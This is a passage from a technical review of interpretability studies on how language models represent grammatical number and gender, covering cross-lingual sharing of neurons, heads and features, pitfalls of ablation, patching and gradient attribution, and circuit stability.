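| Llama-3.1-8B | prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | nothing | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Removing the plural feature works much better than adding it in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b, but adding it works better in Llama-3.1-8B. For the two larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every feature of the embeddings because selecting candidates by gradient had missed important ones. They did not trace the later stages, so the replication covers how these models mark number at the noun but not how number reaches the verb.

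The difference between removing and adding plural features is poor evidence for a privative code. Pythia-70M has eight plural features that matter across a relative clause, some of them strongest for people and others for objects. The scores for removing each feature separately add up to 3.6, more than three times the effect of changing the noun, while the scores for adding each one add up to only 0.79. This could happen if a plural verb needed several of the features together, because removing any one would then have a large effect and adding one would have little. The same could be true of a model that represents both singular and plural. This explanation would also fit Llama-3.1-8B, where one feature dominates, but it fits Gemma-2-2b less well, because one feature dominates there too.

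The near-absence of singular features is more relevant. Of all the embedding features that mattered in the three models, only one was high on singular nouns, in Llama-3.1-8B when the subject and verb were adjacent. (Pythia-70M did have singular noun features in a fourth set of sentences, with long relative clauses.) However, a model can represent singular even if its SAE has no singular feature. Suppose the model represents singular as −a and plural as +a. The SAE can put −a into its constant vector and add 2a whenever a noun is plural. A plural feature is then enough to represent both numbers, and SAE training favours using few features at a time.

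Telling the two codes apart requires comparing singular nouns with words that have no number. Yao and colleagues made this comparison in Pythia-1B. Their ten subject neurons were highly active on plural nouns, but about as active on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. This is better evidence than the SAE results because it doesn't depend on an SAE's constant, and the search could also have found neurons that respond to singular nouns.

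At the verb, singular has its own signal and is not just the absence of a plural one. The most important output feature in Pythia-70M promotes singular verbs by default, and a plural noun acts mainly by suppressing that feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov could not determine what produces this default. Neuron 2069 in Gemma 2B also actively signals both numbers, with negative values for singular and positive values for plural. But the negative value could be a default that occurs whenever there is no plural subject, and the study did not test prompts without a subject.

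### Defaults in an LSTM and in GPT-2

The idea of a singular default predates these transformer studies. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) examined the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found two number units. They split each internal value into a part that came from a chosen phrase and a part that came from everything else, including the constants the network adds at every step regardless of input. They then checked which verb the network would choose from one part alone.

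| Sentences | Full model | Subject only | Constants only | Subject without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, no other noun | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| Plural subject, no other noun | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 100% |
| Singular subject, plural attractor | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural subject, singular attractor | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

The constants alone nearly always favour a singular verb, and a plural verb needs evidence from the subject. The amounts depend on how the method divides credit between interacting parts. An earlier version of the method gave 7.7% instead of 69.7% for the last figure in the first row, but the default was singular under both versions.

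Word frequency doesn't obviously explain this default. In the LSTM's training text, the plural verb forms were more than five times as common as the singular ones, though that count may include infinitives such as "to greet". Jumelet and colleagues also found a default for pronouns, but it was the more common word, "he". Early in training, the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied also preferred singular verbs whatever the subject.

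Finlayson and colleagues seem to disagree, since they took GPT-2's larger margins after plural subjects as a sign that it defaults to plural verbs. They cited Jumelet and colleagues in support, although that study had found the opposite.

The margins are compatible with either a singular or a plural default. Suppose a model favours singular verbs by 2 logits by default, and detecting a plural subject adds 5 logits in favour of plural verbs. Its margin for the correct verb is then 2 logits after singular subjects and 5 − 2 = 3 after plural ones. A model with a plural default of 0.5 logits and a signal that adds 2.5 logits in favour of the verb form matching the subject would have the same margins, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

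In GPT-2 medium, an earlier plural noun, as in "The friends that the lawyer likes", helps plural subjects and harms singular ones. This fits a plural signal better than two equally strong values for singular and plural. With two such values, an earlier singular noun should have helped singular subjects and harmed plural ones, but "The friend that the lawyer likes" and "The friend that the lawyers like" both had slightly smaller margins than sentences without the extra noun. The earlier noun seems to interfere strongly only when it is plural, a pattern also seen with 4:attn:429 in Pythia-70M.

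## Do different languages share the same number and gender units?

Most of the agreement studies so far tested English, where a present-tense verb usually changes only in the third person singular. A Spanish verb changes with almost every person and number. A model trained on several languages could learn separate units for each language or use the same units wherever a verb has to agree. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues found mostly separate neurons. Later studies of larger models found much more sharing, but they also examined other kinds of units.

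### Thirty neurons in five languages

Mueller and colleagues translated English templates from Finlayson and colleagues into French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and used up to 200 sentences per structure. They measured each hidden-state neuron's natural indirect effect when the subject changed number. They tested two multilingual models: XGLM (564 million parameters), which predicts the next word, and multilingual BERT, which fills in masked words. They also tested a separate masked model for each language. Subjects and verbs had to be single tokens, so the sentences contain only common words from languages with plenty of training text.

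Every language had two patterns across layers, as English does, and in the multilingual models these patterns were very similar across languages. But two languages can use the same layers and different neurons, so the researchers compared the 30 strongest neurons for each language and structure.

Two random sets of 30 neurons can share a member by chance. For the 9,984 neurons of multilingual BERT, the probability is

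1 − C(9954, 30) / C(9984, 30) ≈ 0.086

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The same formula gives about 0.035 for XGLM, which has 25,600 neurons. By the usual 5% standard, then, a single shared neuron would be significant in XGLM but not in multilingual BERT, so a "significant" overlap can be very small.

In XGLM, the overlap in agreement neurons between languages was significant for every pair of structures. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences that separate the subject from the verb. Most agreement neurons in XGLM were still specific to one language, and two languages shared far fewer of them than two structures within one language did. The shared neurons did not seem tied to a particular structure. The neurons for simple English sentences overlapped about as much with those for French sentences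 containing a relative clause as with those for simple French sentences.

English overlapped most with French, although it is more closely related to German and Dutch. Mueller and colleagues suggest shared vocabulary and similar word order as reasons. Vocabulary does seem to matter, because the top 30 neurons changed considerably when the researchers repeated the English test with shorter, more common words, such as "cats" instead of "managers". If those neurons responded only to agreement, the set should have stayed nearly the same. Translation also replaces every word, so some of the difference between languages may come from the words rather than the grammar.

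The comparison with common word pairs such as "police officer" had suggested that these neurons are not just important for predictions in general. A second control used typical properties of objects, such as "red apple" and "square TV", with the two words either adjacent or separated, as in "The apple is red". In English, the top neurons for this control also had almost no overlap with the agreement neurons. An untrained version of multilingual BERT showed almost no overlap between structures.

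### Neurons that work against agreement

Mueller and colleagues expected agreement to take up fewer neurons in a multilingual model, because each language has a smaller share of the parameters. To test this, they patched more and more neurons, starting with the strongest. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of neurons patched when the effect matched the total effect of changing the subject, and the second is the percentage patched when the effect peaked. All figures are for simple sentences.

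| Language | Model for one language | Multilingual BERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 8.7 | 4.5 / 16.5 |
| French | 6.7 / 10.6 | 3.8 / 29.8 | 3.5 / 24.0 |
| German | 1.0 / 8.7 | 1.0 / 6.7 | 1.5 / 18.0 |
| Dutch | 1.0 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 2.9 | 0.5 / 37.5 |
| Finnish | 1.0 / 4.8 | – | – |

The results do not support the expectation. Multilingual BERT peaked later than the single-language models in English and French but earlier in German and Dutch. Many of the first figures are the smallest the method could produce, because the researchers added about 1% of the neurons at a time in the BERT models and 0.5% in XGLM.

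After the peak, adding more neurons reduced the effect. In multilingual BERT, patching the best group had an effect of about 340, while patching every neuron had almost none. Mueller and colleagues conclude that many neurons weakly oppose agreement and that tests of a model's output underestimate how sensitive its neurons are to grammar.

Part of this rise and fall comes from adding the most helpful neurons first, which tends to produce a peak above the total if some neurons have negative effects. Intervening on only the helpful neurons also puts the model in a state that no real sentence would produce. The figure of 340 shows that these neurons can change the verb, but it is weak evidence that multilingual BERT has a strong preference for correct verbs that other neurons cancel out.

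### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found much more sharing in Gemma 2B. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, they applied activation patching to English sentences that had a relative clause after the subject, then to Spanish sentences with the same structure. The same three attention heads stood out in both languages. Head 7 in layer 13 and head 4 in layer 17 promoted the correct verb, and head 7 in layer 17 worked against it. The layer-13 feed-forward block, which contains neuron 2069, was also important in both languages.

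The layer-13 head writes the subject's number along one direction, u, which the researchers found using only English sentences. They then changed the head's output, a, at the last token of the Spanish sentences:

a′ = a ± αu

Adding the English direction made Gemma predict a plural Spanish verb after a singular subject, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same. This is better evidence of sharing than overlap between two lists of neurons, because a direction found in one language changes which verb form the model predicts in the other. However, the researchers tuned the strength α on a separate set of sentences, so the change may be larger than any that ordinary text produces.

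Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had an attention head with a similar role. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones.

The model relied more on the layer-17 feed-forward block for Spanish than for English, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found neurons in that block specific to languages other than English. Neuron 2069 behaves less consistently outside the verbs they tested, forms of "to be" and "to have". Its negative values promote the singular verbs "is" and "has", but also plural verbs such as Spanish *continúan* ("they continue") and Italian *sembrano* ("they seem").

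### Attention heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison of attention heads to 29 languages and five model families. Each prompt named a verb and ended with a pronoun, and the model had to supply the matching present-tense form. The corrupted prompt had a different pronoun. The researchers patched the output of each head and recorded the effects in a map with one value per head. They then correlated the maps of different languages, ignoring the sign of each effect.

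In all five families, the maps of languages with verb agreement resembled one another, even when the languages were not closely related. The resemblance was greatest when the researchers measured the difference between the scores of the two competing verb endings, rather than the score of the correct ending alone. The maps of the four languages that do not change the verb in these contexts were much less similar to the rest. The English map was closer to those of the languages with agreement when the prompt called for a third-person singular verb.

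Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads across languages that require the same grammatical operation. The evidence that languages with agreement share heads is better than the evidence that other languages use different ones. If the verb stays the same whatever the pronoun, patching has little to restore, and the resulting map of head effects may be mostly noise. Noisy maps would correlate poorly even if the model processed the languages in the same way.

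Gidi and colleagues also compared how attention heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages divided their attention between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt. The average similarity was about 0.93. However, the rest of the prompt received more than two thirds of the attention in every group of languages, so even unrelated heads could have similar profiles. They acknowledge that their prompts differ from ordinary sentences and that they did not examine feed-forward blocks.

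### Features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for sparse autoencoder features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Using annotated sentences in 23 languages, they trained probes on each model's middle layer to detect properties such as plural number, past tense and feminine gender. For each property and language, they estimated which 32 features had the largest effect on the probe's output. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and the overlap was larger for properties that many languages mark, such as number.

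They then set to zero every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, which is near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered accuracy to 64%. These results show what a probe can detect in the model, but the model may not use the same features when it generates text.

In a more direct test, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to a multiple of its highest observed value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation and rarely affected the other properties, so some features can control grammar in several languages. But the values had to be far higher than normal, the best setting depended on the property and the language, and some of the output was nonsense. The researchers also noticed features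 that strongly affected a probe but had little influence on what the model wrote, so a high rank with the probe is not enough to identify the features that control grammar.

### Model size, training data or unit?

XGLM and multilingual BERT are small compared with Llama-3-8B, so larger models may simply share more. But size alone does not guarantee a large overlap between individual neurons. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that English and Russian agreement had 10% of their top neurons in common and English and Chinese agreement only 2.2%, where chance would give 1%. (The Chinese tests covered pronouns and the classifiers that Chinese places between numerals and nouns, because Chinese verbs do not agree.)

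Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the neurons they linked to subject-verb agreement in 90 languages. The overlap between two languages ranged from none for Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. In a subset of 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more neurons. Grammar may not be the only reason, because similar languages often share vocabulary too. The team chose the neurons by their activity and did not test whether the shared ones control agreement in both languages.

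The mix of languages in the training data seems to matter less. More than 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while Cohere's Aya was designed for 23 languages, yet Brinkmann and colleagues found similar amounts of sharing in both. But they trained the autoencoders for both models on mostly English text, which could have favoured features that English uses and hidden differences between the models.

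The choice of unit and measure probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose each neuron's effect in a language is the sum of a shared part and a language-specific part, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The effects in two languages would then have a correlation of 0.5, but only two or three of the top 30 neurons, out of 9,984, would be the same in both. Comparing only the top neurons would make the languages look nearly separate, even though a comparison of all the effects would show substantial sharing.

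A direction can also combine small contributions from hundreds of neurons, even if none of them ranks in the top 30. Mueller and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a shared direction like the one in Gemma. However, none of these studies compared neurons, heads and features in the same model, and XGLM and multilingual BERT differ in training method as well as size, so it remains unclear how much each factor contributes.

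### Sharing between constructions

Kumon and Yanaka asked the same question within one language. They looked for shared mechanisms in English sentences where a word such as "who" fills a role later in the sentence, which linguists call a filler-gap dependency. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so another object such as "her" cannot follow. They tested seven constructions with this dependency, including "It was the man that the boss scared".

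In Pythia-1B, patching pointed to the same three attention heads in every construction, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism. But the researchers found no common mechanism for "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. The important heads and feed-forward blocks varied across eight such contexts.

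Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three Pythia heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Its accuracy on subject-verb agreement improved, but only in sentences where a distracting noun came between the subject and the verb. They suggest that the heads help track sentence structure in general.

This is weak evidence that agreement and filler-gap dependencies share a mechanism. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in the same model contains only a layer-13 head. Strengthening the three heads also noticeably improved the model's performance in several other categories of grammar, including words like "any". Patching had found no shared mechanism for those words, so the benefit may be quite general.

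### Grammatical gender

Few researchers have intervened on grammatical gender inside a model, and other studies test only the model's output. For example, *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) introduces a new French noun with *le* or *la*, then tests whether the model predicts the masculine or feminine form of an adjective, such as *vert* or *verte* ("green").

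Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, studied the vectors themselves. They wrote a program that changes a noun's gender or number in real Spanish sentences, along with the words that agree with it. *El programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer") becomes *la programadora talentosa*, and the rest of the sentence stays the same. A native speaker judged 76 % of a sample of the gender changes to be correct. For each of N pairs, the researchers subtracted the word's vector in the feminine sentence from its vector in the masculine one, then took the average:

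ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ (rᵢ,masc − rᵢ,fem)

In multilingual BERT, the average gender change for nouns had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the change for adjectives (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but only 0.58 with the change for determiners such as *el* and *la*. For number, the similarities were 0.88 and 0.59. So even within one language, the model represents gender and number somewhat differently on different kinds of words.

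To test whether ψ affects predictions, the researchers hid a word and added or subtracted ψ from the vector that a multilingual version of RoBERTa used to predict it. They compared the resulting predictions with those for the sentence of the opposite gender. The shift removed about 86% of the difference between the two sets of predictions for determiners and about 61% for adjectives. A single average direction can therefore reproduce much of the effect of changing gender. But this intervention changes the vector at the word being predicted, so it does not show how information about the noun's gender reaches that position.

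The experiment also cannot separate grammatical gender from the gender of the person or animal described. Amini and colleagues had to use nouns for people and other living things, because a noun like *puente* ("bridge") has only one gender. Changing *programador* to *programadora* changes the programmer's gender as well as the noun's. This may explain why, in the same study, the model assigned *hermosa* ("beautiful") a higher probability with feminine nouns and *racional* ("rational") a higher probability with masculine ones. Activation patching on sentences that contain invented nouns for objects could avoid the problem, since such a noun can be given either gender.

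Brinkmann and colleagues found some evidence that languages share features. One feature was among the most influential for the gender probes in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Gender and number features also overlap. Of the features shared between languages, masculine and singular had 40.6% in common, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of properties. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the high overlap to words that mark both, such as French *il* ("he").

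Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, intervened on attention heads in three translation models. Their English sentences contained a pronoun that reveals a worker's gender, as in "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". The model had to choose a masculine or feminine article for "housekeeper" in Italian, French or Spanish. The researchers ranked heads by their attention to the pronoun and set the top ones to zero, using only sentences the model had translated correctly. The ranges below cover the three target languages. The last column gives the share of masculine translations when the pronoun did not reveal the person's gender.

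| Model | Heads removed | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine | Masculine without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4–6 | 74–79% | 4–10% | 73–78% |
| GemmaX2 | 12–17 | 50–52% | 5–8% | 73–78% |
| TowerPlus | 7–16 | 19–28% | 1% | 89–93% |

Removing up to 20 random heads had little effect, so the selected heads help carry the pronoun's gender. Manna and colleagues interpret the difference between feminine and masculine as a correction mechanism, in which the model overrides a masculine default only when it has a clear cue. The heads need not be specific to feminine gender, because losing any information about the pronoun would leave the model with its default. TowerPlus has the strongest masculine default but the fewest changes to masculine, so the pronoun's gender probably also reaches the article by other routes.

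The heads that attended most to the pronoun were largely the same for every target language. But every translation started from English, so these heads always attended to an English "he" or "she". This overlap could occur even if the model had separate units for the grammatical gender of Italian, French and Spanish nouns.

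## How can an intervention give a misleading answer?

When Finlayson and colleagues looked for attention heads involved in agreement in GPT-2 small, patching the heads gave different results from setting them to zero. Both results can be correct because the two interventions measure different things, and neither is a general measure of how much a head matters.

### Zero, mean or patched values

Suppose unit A adds 3 logits in favour of singular verbs, whatever the subject. Unit B adds 0.5 in favour of singular verbs after "key" and 0.5 in favour of plural verbs after "keys". The table shows how far each intervention moves the logit difference after "key".

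| Intervention | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 3 | 0.5 |
| Set to the average over both subjects | 0 | 0.5 |
| Patch from "keys" | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks A far above B, although only B responds to the subject. A may produce a default like the one Jumelet and colleagues found in an LSTM, but it can't make the verb agree with the subject. A unit may also never take the value zero on real text, as Lu and colleagues suspected of the LSTM's number units.

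Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the replacement value partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. For example, they study a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each character. Setting the connection to zero removes that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation instead replaces the connection's value with one from another input, which contains the same position information, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

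Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling. They compared the results with the circuit needed under zero ablation, which none of the methods fully recovered. Miller and colleagues made all three methods score connections and compared the results with the circuit needed under resampling instead. Each method recovered that circuit perfectly.

Adding random noise to a word can even reverse the apparent role of a head. In the "John and Mary" sentences, head 0.10 of GPT-2 small normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. The head seemed to harm the prediction when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, but not when they replaced it with another name. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in the early-middle layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however,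 replacement gave the sharper peak.

### Scores that depend on the formula

The original test of the "John and Mary" circuit gave a faithfulness of 87%. It replaced whole heads with their averages at the word positions the circuit specified. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Using values from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every position. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than dividing one average by another.

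Individual prompts can have absurd scores. Some "John and Mary" prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced a similar problem in GPT-2 small's verb agreement. They measured unfaithfulness as

U = | 1 − Q_circuit / Q_model |

where Q is the change in the preference for singular over plural verbs when the subject changes from plural to singular. For one prompt, U was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they allowed a larger circuit.

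Very high values of U usually came from prompts for which Q_model was close to zero. If the full model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, U is 5, although the changes differ by only 0.05. If the changes are 0.60 and 0.48, U is only 0.2, although they differ by 0.12. U can therefore be very high because the model barely distinguishes the two subjects in that sentence, even if the circuit isn't missing anything important.

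### When other components compensate

If removing a component barely changes the output, the component may be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its loss. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, researchers switched off the heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, and backup heads took over much of the copying. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla.

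Part of this self-repair happens without a backup component, because the final normalisation rescales whatever remains. Suppose the residual stream favours "are" by 6 before normalisation, one head supplies 1.5 of that, and the normalisation divides by 2. The head contributes 0.75 of the model's 3 logits. Removing the head leaves 4.5, but it also makes the vector smaller, so the normalisation might divide by 1.8, giving 2.5 logits. The measured drop is therefore 0.5 logits, which understates the head's contribution by a third. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found that rescaling explains some of the compensation, and that the amount varies greatly between prompts.

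Self-repair could affect some of the findings on gender. Trinley and colleagues switched off the heads that connect an occupation with its pronoun, which barely affected Llama-3.1-8B but did far more damage in two other models. Llama may rely less on such heads, or it may compensate better for losing them. To find out, researchers could hold the later components at their original values and measure the heads' direct effect on the pronoun. A large direct effect but a small overall effect would suggest compensation. Researchers could also switch off the suspected backups at the same time as the heads.

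### Patching through a dormant route

A large effect can also mislead. Distributed alignment search (DAS) had the largest effects in *CausalGym*, but it may sometimes produce them through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this possibility in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

A vector could have two coordinates, (c, d), where c is −1 after "key" and 1 after "keys", but no later component uses it. Changing d would change the verb, but d is 0 after both words. Patching either coordinate alone from one prompt into the other therefore has no effect.

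We now patch from "keys" into "key" along the direction a = (0.71, 0.71). The vector for "key" is (−1, 0) and the vector for "keys" is (1, 0), so their values along a are −0.71 and 0.71. The patch multiplies a by the difference, 1.41, and adds the result, (1, 1), to the vector for "key". This gives (0, 1), and the verb changes because d now has a value that neither prompt produces. The experiment seems to show that the model uses a to choose the verb, although d never carried the number.

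Makelov and colleagues reported a case in GPT-2 small, using the "John and Mary" sentences. DAS found an effective direction inside a feed-forward block, but most of its effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this interpretation in a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitively correct explanations also meet it, and that the practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. A model can spread a variable over several coordinates, so it may still use a direction even if the next layer ignores part of it. But the toy example still shows that a successful patch doesn't prove that a model normally uses a direction.

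Comparing the patched values with ordinary ones helps. Solinsky and Pakhomov ruled out the Pythia-70M feature 4:mlp:961 in this way. Their measure, Cliff's delta, compares every singular prompt with every plural one:

δ = P(singular value higher) − P(plural value higher)

They kept features with δ above 0.7 or below −0.7. If there are no ties, that means the same side is higher in at least 85% of the comparisons. The coordinate d in the toy example would have a δ of 0, so they would not have kept it.

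### When gradients mispredict a patch

Searches that use gradients can miss units that patching would find. For sentences like "The man in the park", Solinsky and Pakhomov took the 60 features with the strongest gradients and found three in Pythia-70M's first feed-forward block that made the verb plural. For sentences like "The man that the dog", the same search found only one of the three. When they patched the other two, both had a strong effect on these sentences as well. The gradient search also picked out features that turned out not to matter.

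The problem was worse in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this to gradients shrinking in the earlier layers, so they patched every embedding feature in those models, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. In Pythia-70M, an exhaustive search found nothing the gradients had missed.

EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging gradients between two prompts, but it gives every step equal weight. Wu and colleagues propose an alternative, CEAP, that weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves in that step. For K steps, the two scores of an activation a are

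EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀)/K · Σₖ ∂M/∂a at step k

CEAP: Σₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ) · ∂M/∂a at step k

where M is the measure of the model's preference and k runs from 0 to K − 1. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. The gradient is 1 at the start and 0 at the midpoint, and the true effect is 1. EAP-IG gives ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, while CEAP gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. A second activation with a steady effect of 0.7 would get 0.7 from both methods, so EAP-IG would rank the two in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's underlying score, computed exactly, always ranks such separate, additive contributions correctly and that EAP-IG's does not.

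Better gradients can't remove all the variation between searches. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), importance scores in GPT-2 small vary between inputs even when researchers calculate them by exact mediation. Averaging over a different sample of prompts can therefore change which units are selected.

### Template sentences and single-token words

Templates let researchers change one word and keep everything else the same, but the circuit they find may depend on the template. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because nobody can test every way of phrasing the task.

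In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs when patched into another. This is a useful warning for anyone who wants to control a model through a circuit, but it is a single example.

Two circuits can contain different edges and still share a later step or carry the number along similar directions, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove that the model has two unrelated mechanisms for agreement. Testing a circuit on new sentence structures is therefore more informative than comparing lists of edges. For example, the Pythia-1B circuit of Yao and colleagues carried over to simple sentences but not to prompts ending in an adverb.

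Most of these experiments also exclude words that the model splits into several tokens, so their findings on agreement mostly concern common words. Mueller and colleagues could not study XLM-R, a newer multilingual model than multilingual BERT, because it split too many of their nouns and verbs. In Pythia-70M, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". Solinsky and Pakhomov left out such verbs. They noticed that Pythia seems to use the same features for the last token of a split singular verb as for an unsplit one, but they could not tell how the model predicts the first token.

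### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Wu and colleagues tested how much circuits change with the sample of prompts by drawing four sets of 1,000 from about 10,000 and searching each set separately. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness. But they searched each template separately, so the improvement does not solve the problem of rephrasing.

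*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varied other defensible choices, including the ablation, the metric, the size of the circuit and the wording of the prompts. Circuits of a fixed size scored 0.27 for instability, compared with 0.42 for random sets of the same size. The searches find some real structure, but much of each circuit depends on the researcher's choices. The circuits also differed in function, with almost no agreement beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that even the order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the result.

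Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, tried to make circuits less dependent on wording. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), needs no counterfactual prompts to rank units. It takes 100 prompts for a task, writes five paraphrases of each, and averages the gradients of the model's weights over the paraphrases. For each layer, it then looks for a few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients, treating attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately. The score of a unit u is

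I(u) = C × share(u)

where C measures how closely the gradients of different prompts point the same way in that group of units, and the share measures how much u contributes to the main directions, adjusted for its size.

Zhang and colleagues compared SCA with EAP, EAP-IG and a third variant by patching the top-ranked attention heads. One of the twelve tasks used prompts such as "The photographer wished that", with "The man wished that" as the counterfactual. On this task in GPT-2 small, SCA's top ten heads did better than those of the other methods. SCA was weaker with names, as in "After the long meeting, Ronald said that". It needed 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the effect, while the EAP-IG variants needed 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, SCA also fell behind on both gender tasks.

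SCA is therefore a reasonable way to rank heads when counterfactual prompts are hard to write. There is less evidence that it makes circuits consistent. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of paraphrases only for the "John and Mary" sentences, and did not report how much circuits from different phrasings overlap. Going from 2 to 15 paraphrases should have cut the noise from wording by a factor of about 2.7, but the match with the known circuit fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.65. Averaging over paraphrases may also hide that the model uses different heads for different wordings.

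Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-2 reuses its agreement heads for pronouns. In GPT-2 small, two components that SCA linked to agreement raised the logit difference by 2.20 on the occupation task, compared with 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks. In Pythia-160M, however, agreement components lowered the score on the occupation task by 1.64, while a random set of 22 components raised it by 2.12. So the evidence for shared heads is limited to one small model.

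### What a study should report

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as heads or single neurons
- whether the replacement affects a unit's whole output, one connection or one path
- the replacement value
- the word positions
- whether the change destroys the original signal or restores it
- whether it affects the circuit or everything outside it

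Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which combined these choices differently. Such details are easy to get wrong. For example, Miller and colleagues list the experiments of Vig and colleagues as patching every token, but the neuron experiment patched only the occupation.

The test should match the claim, so a circuit made of connections should be tested by ablating connections. A study should give the exact formula for its score and show the spread over prompts as well as the average. When the full model's effect is close to zero, the raw difference between circuit and model is more useful than a ratio. Random sets of the same size as the circuit provide a baseline.

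A study of gender or number should also show the values its chosen units take in ordinary sentences. If it selected those units by gradient, it should patch them directly, along with a sample of low-ranked units to estimate how many the gradient method missed. The final test should use new sentence structures and new words, including some that the model splits into several tokens.

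## Are stereotypes and the meaning of gendered words carried by the same units?

Debiasing should stop a model from favouring "she" after "the nurse said that" but preserve its preference for "she" after "the woman said that". *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates this goal with two prompts. After "The salesperson laughed because", "he" and "she" should be about equally likely, but after "The king laughed because", "he" should remain much more likely.

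Switching off units can remove stereotypes while preserving the meaning of gendered words only if different units carry the two. Veloso and Schütze found that these units overlap heavily in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for Gemma-2-9B.

### One circuit on another's prompts

Each prompt in GKnow, Veloso and Schütze's dataset, pairs a cue with an expected answer. The cue and the answer each come from one of five categories: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", first names, nouns with a factual gender such as "sister", and stereotyped descriptions such as "nurse" or "nurturing person". For example, the expected answer to "The nurse identifies as" is "female", and the expected answer to "The sister's name is" is "Mary". A prompt counts as stereotypical if its cue or its answer is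 a stereotype, and as factual otherwise. The study used 6,992 of the dataset's 91,490 prompts.

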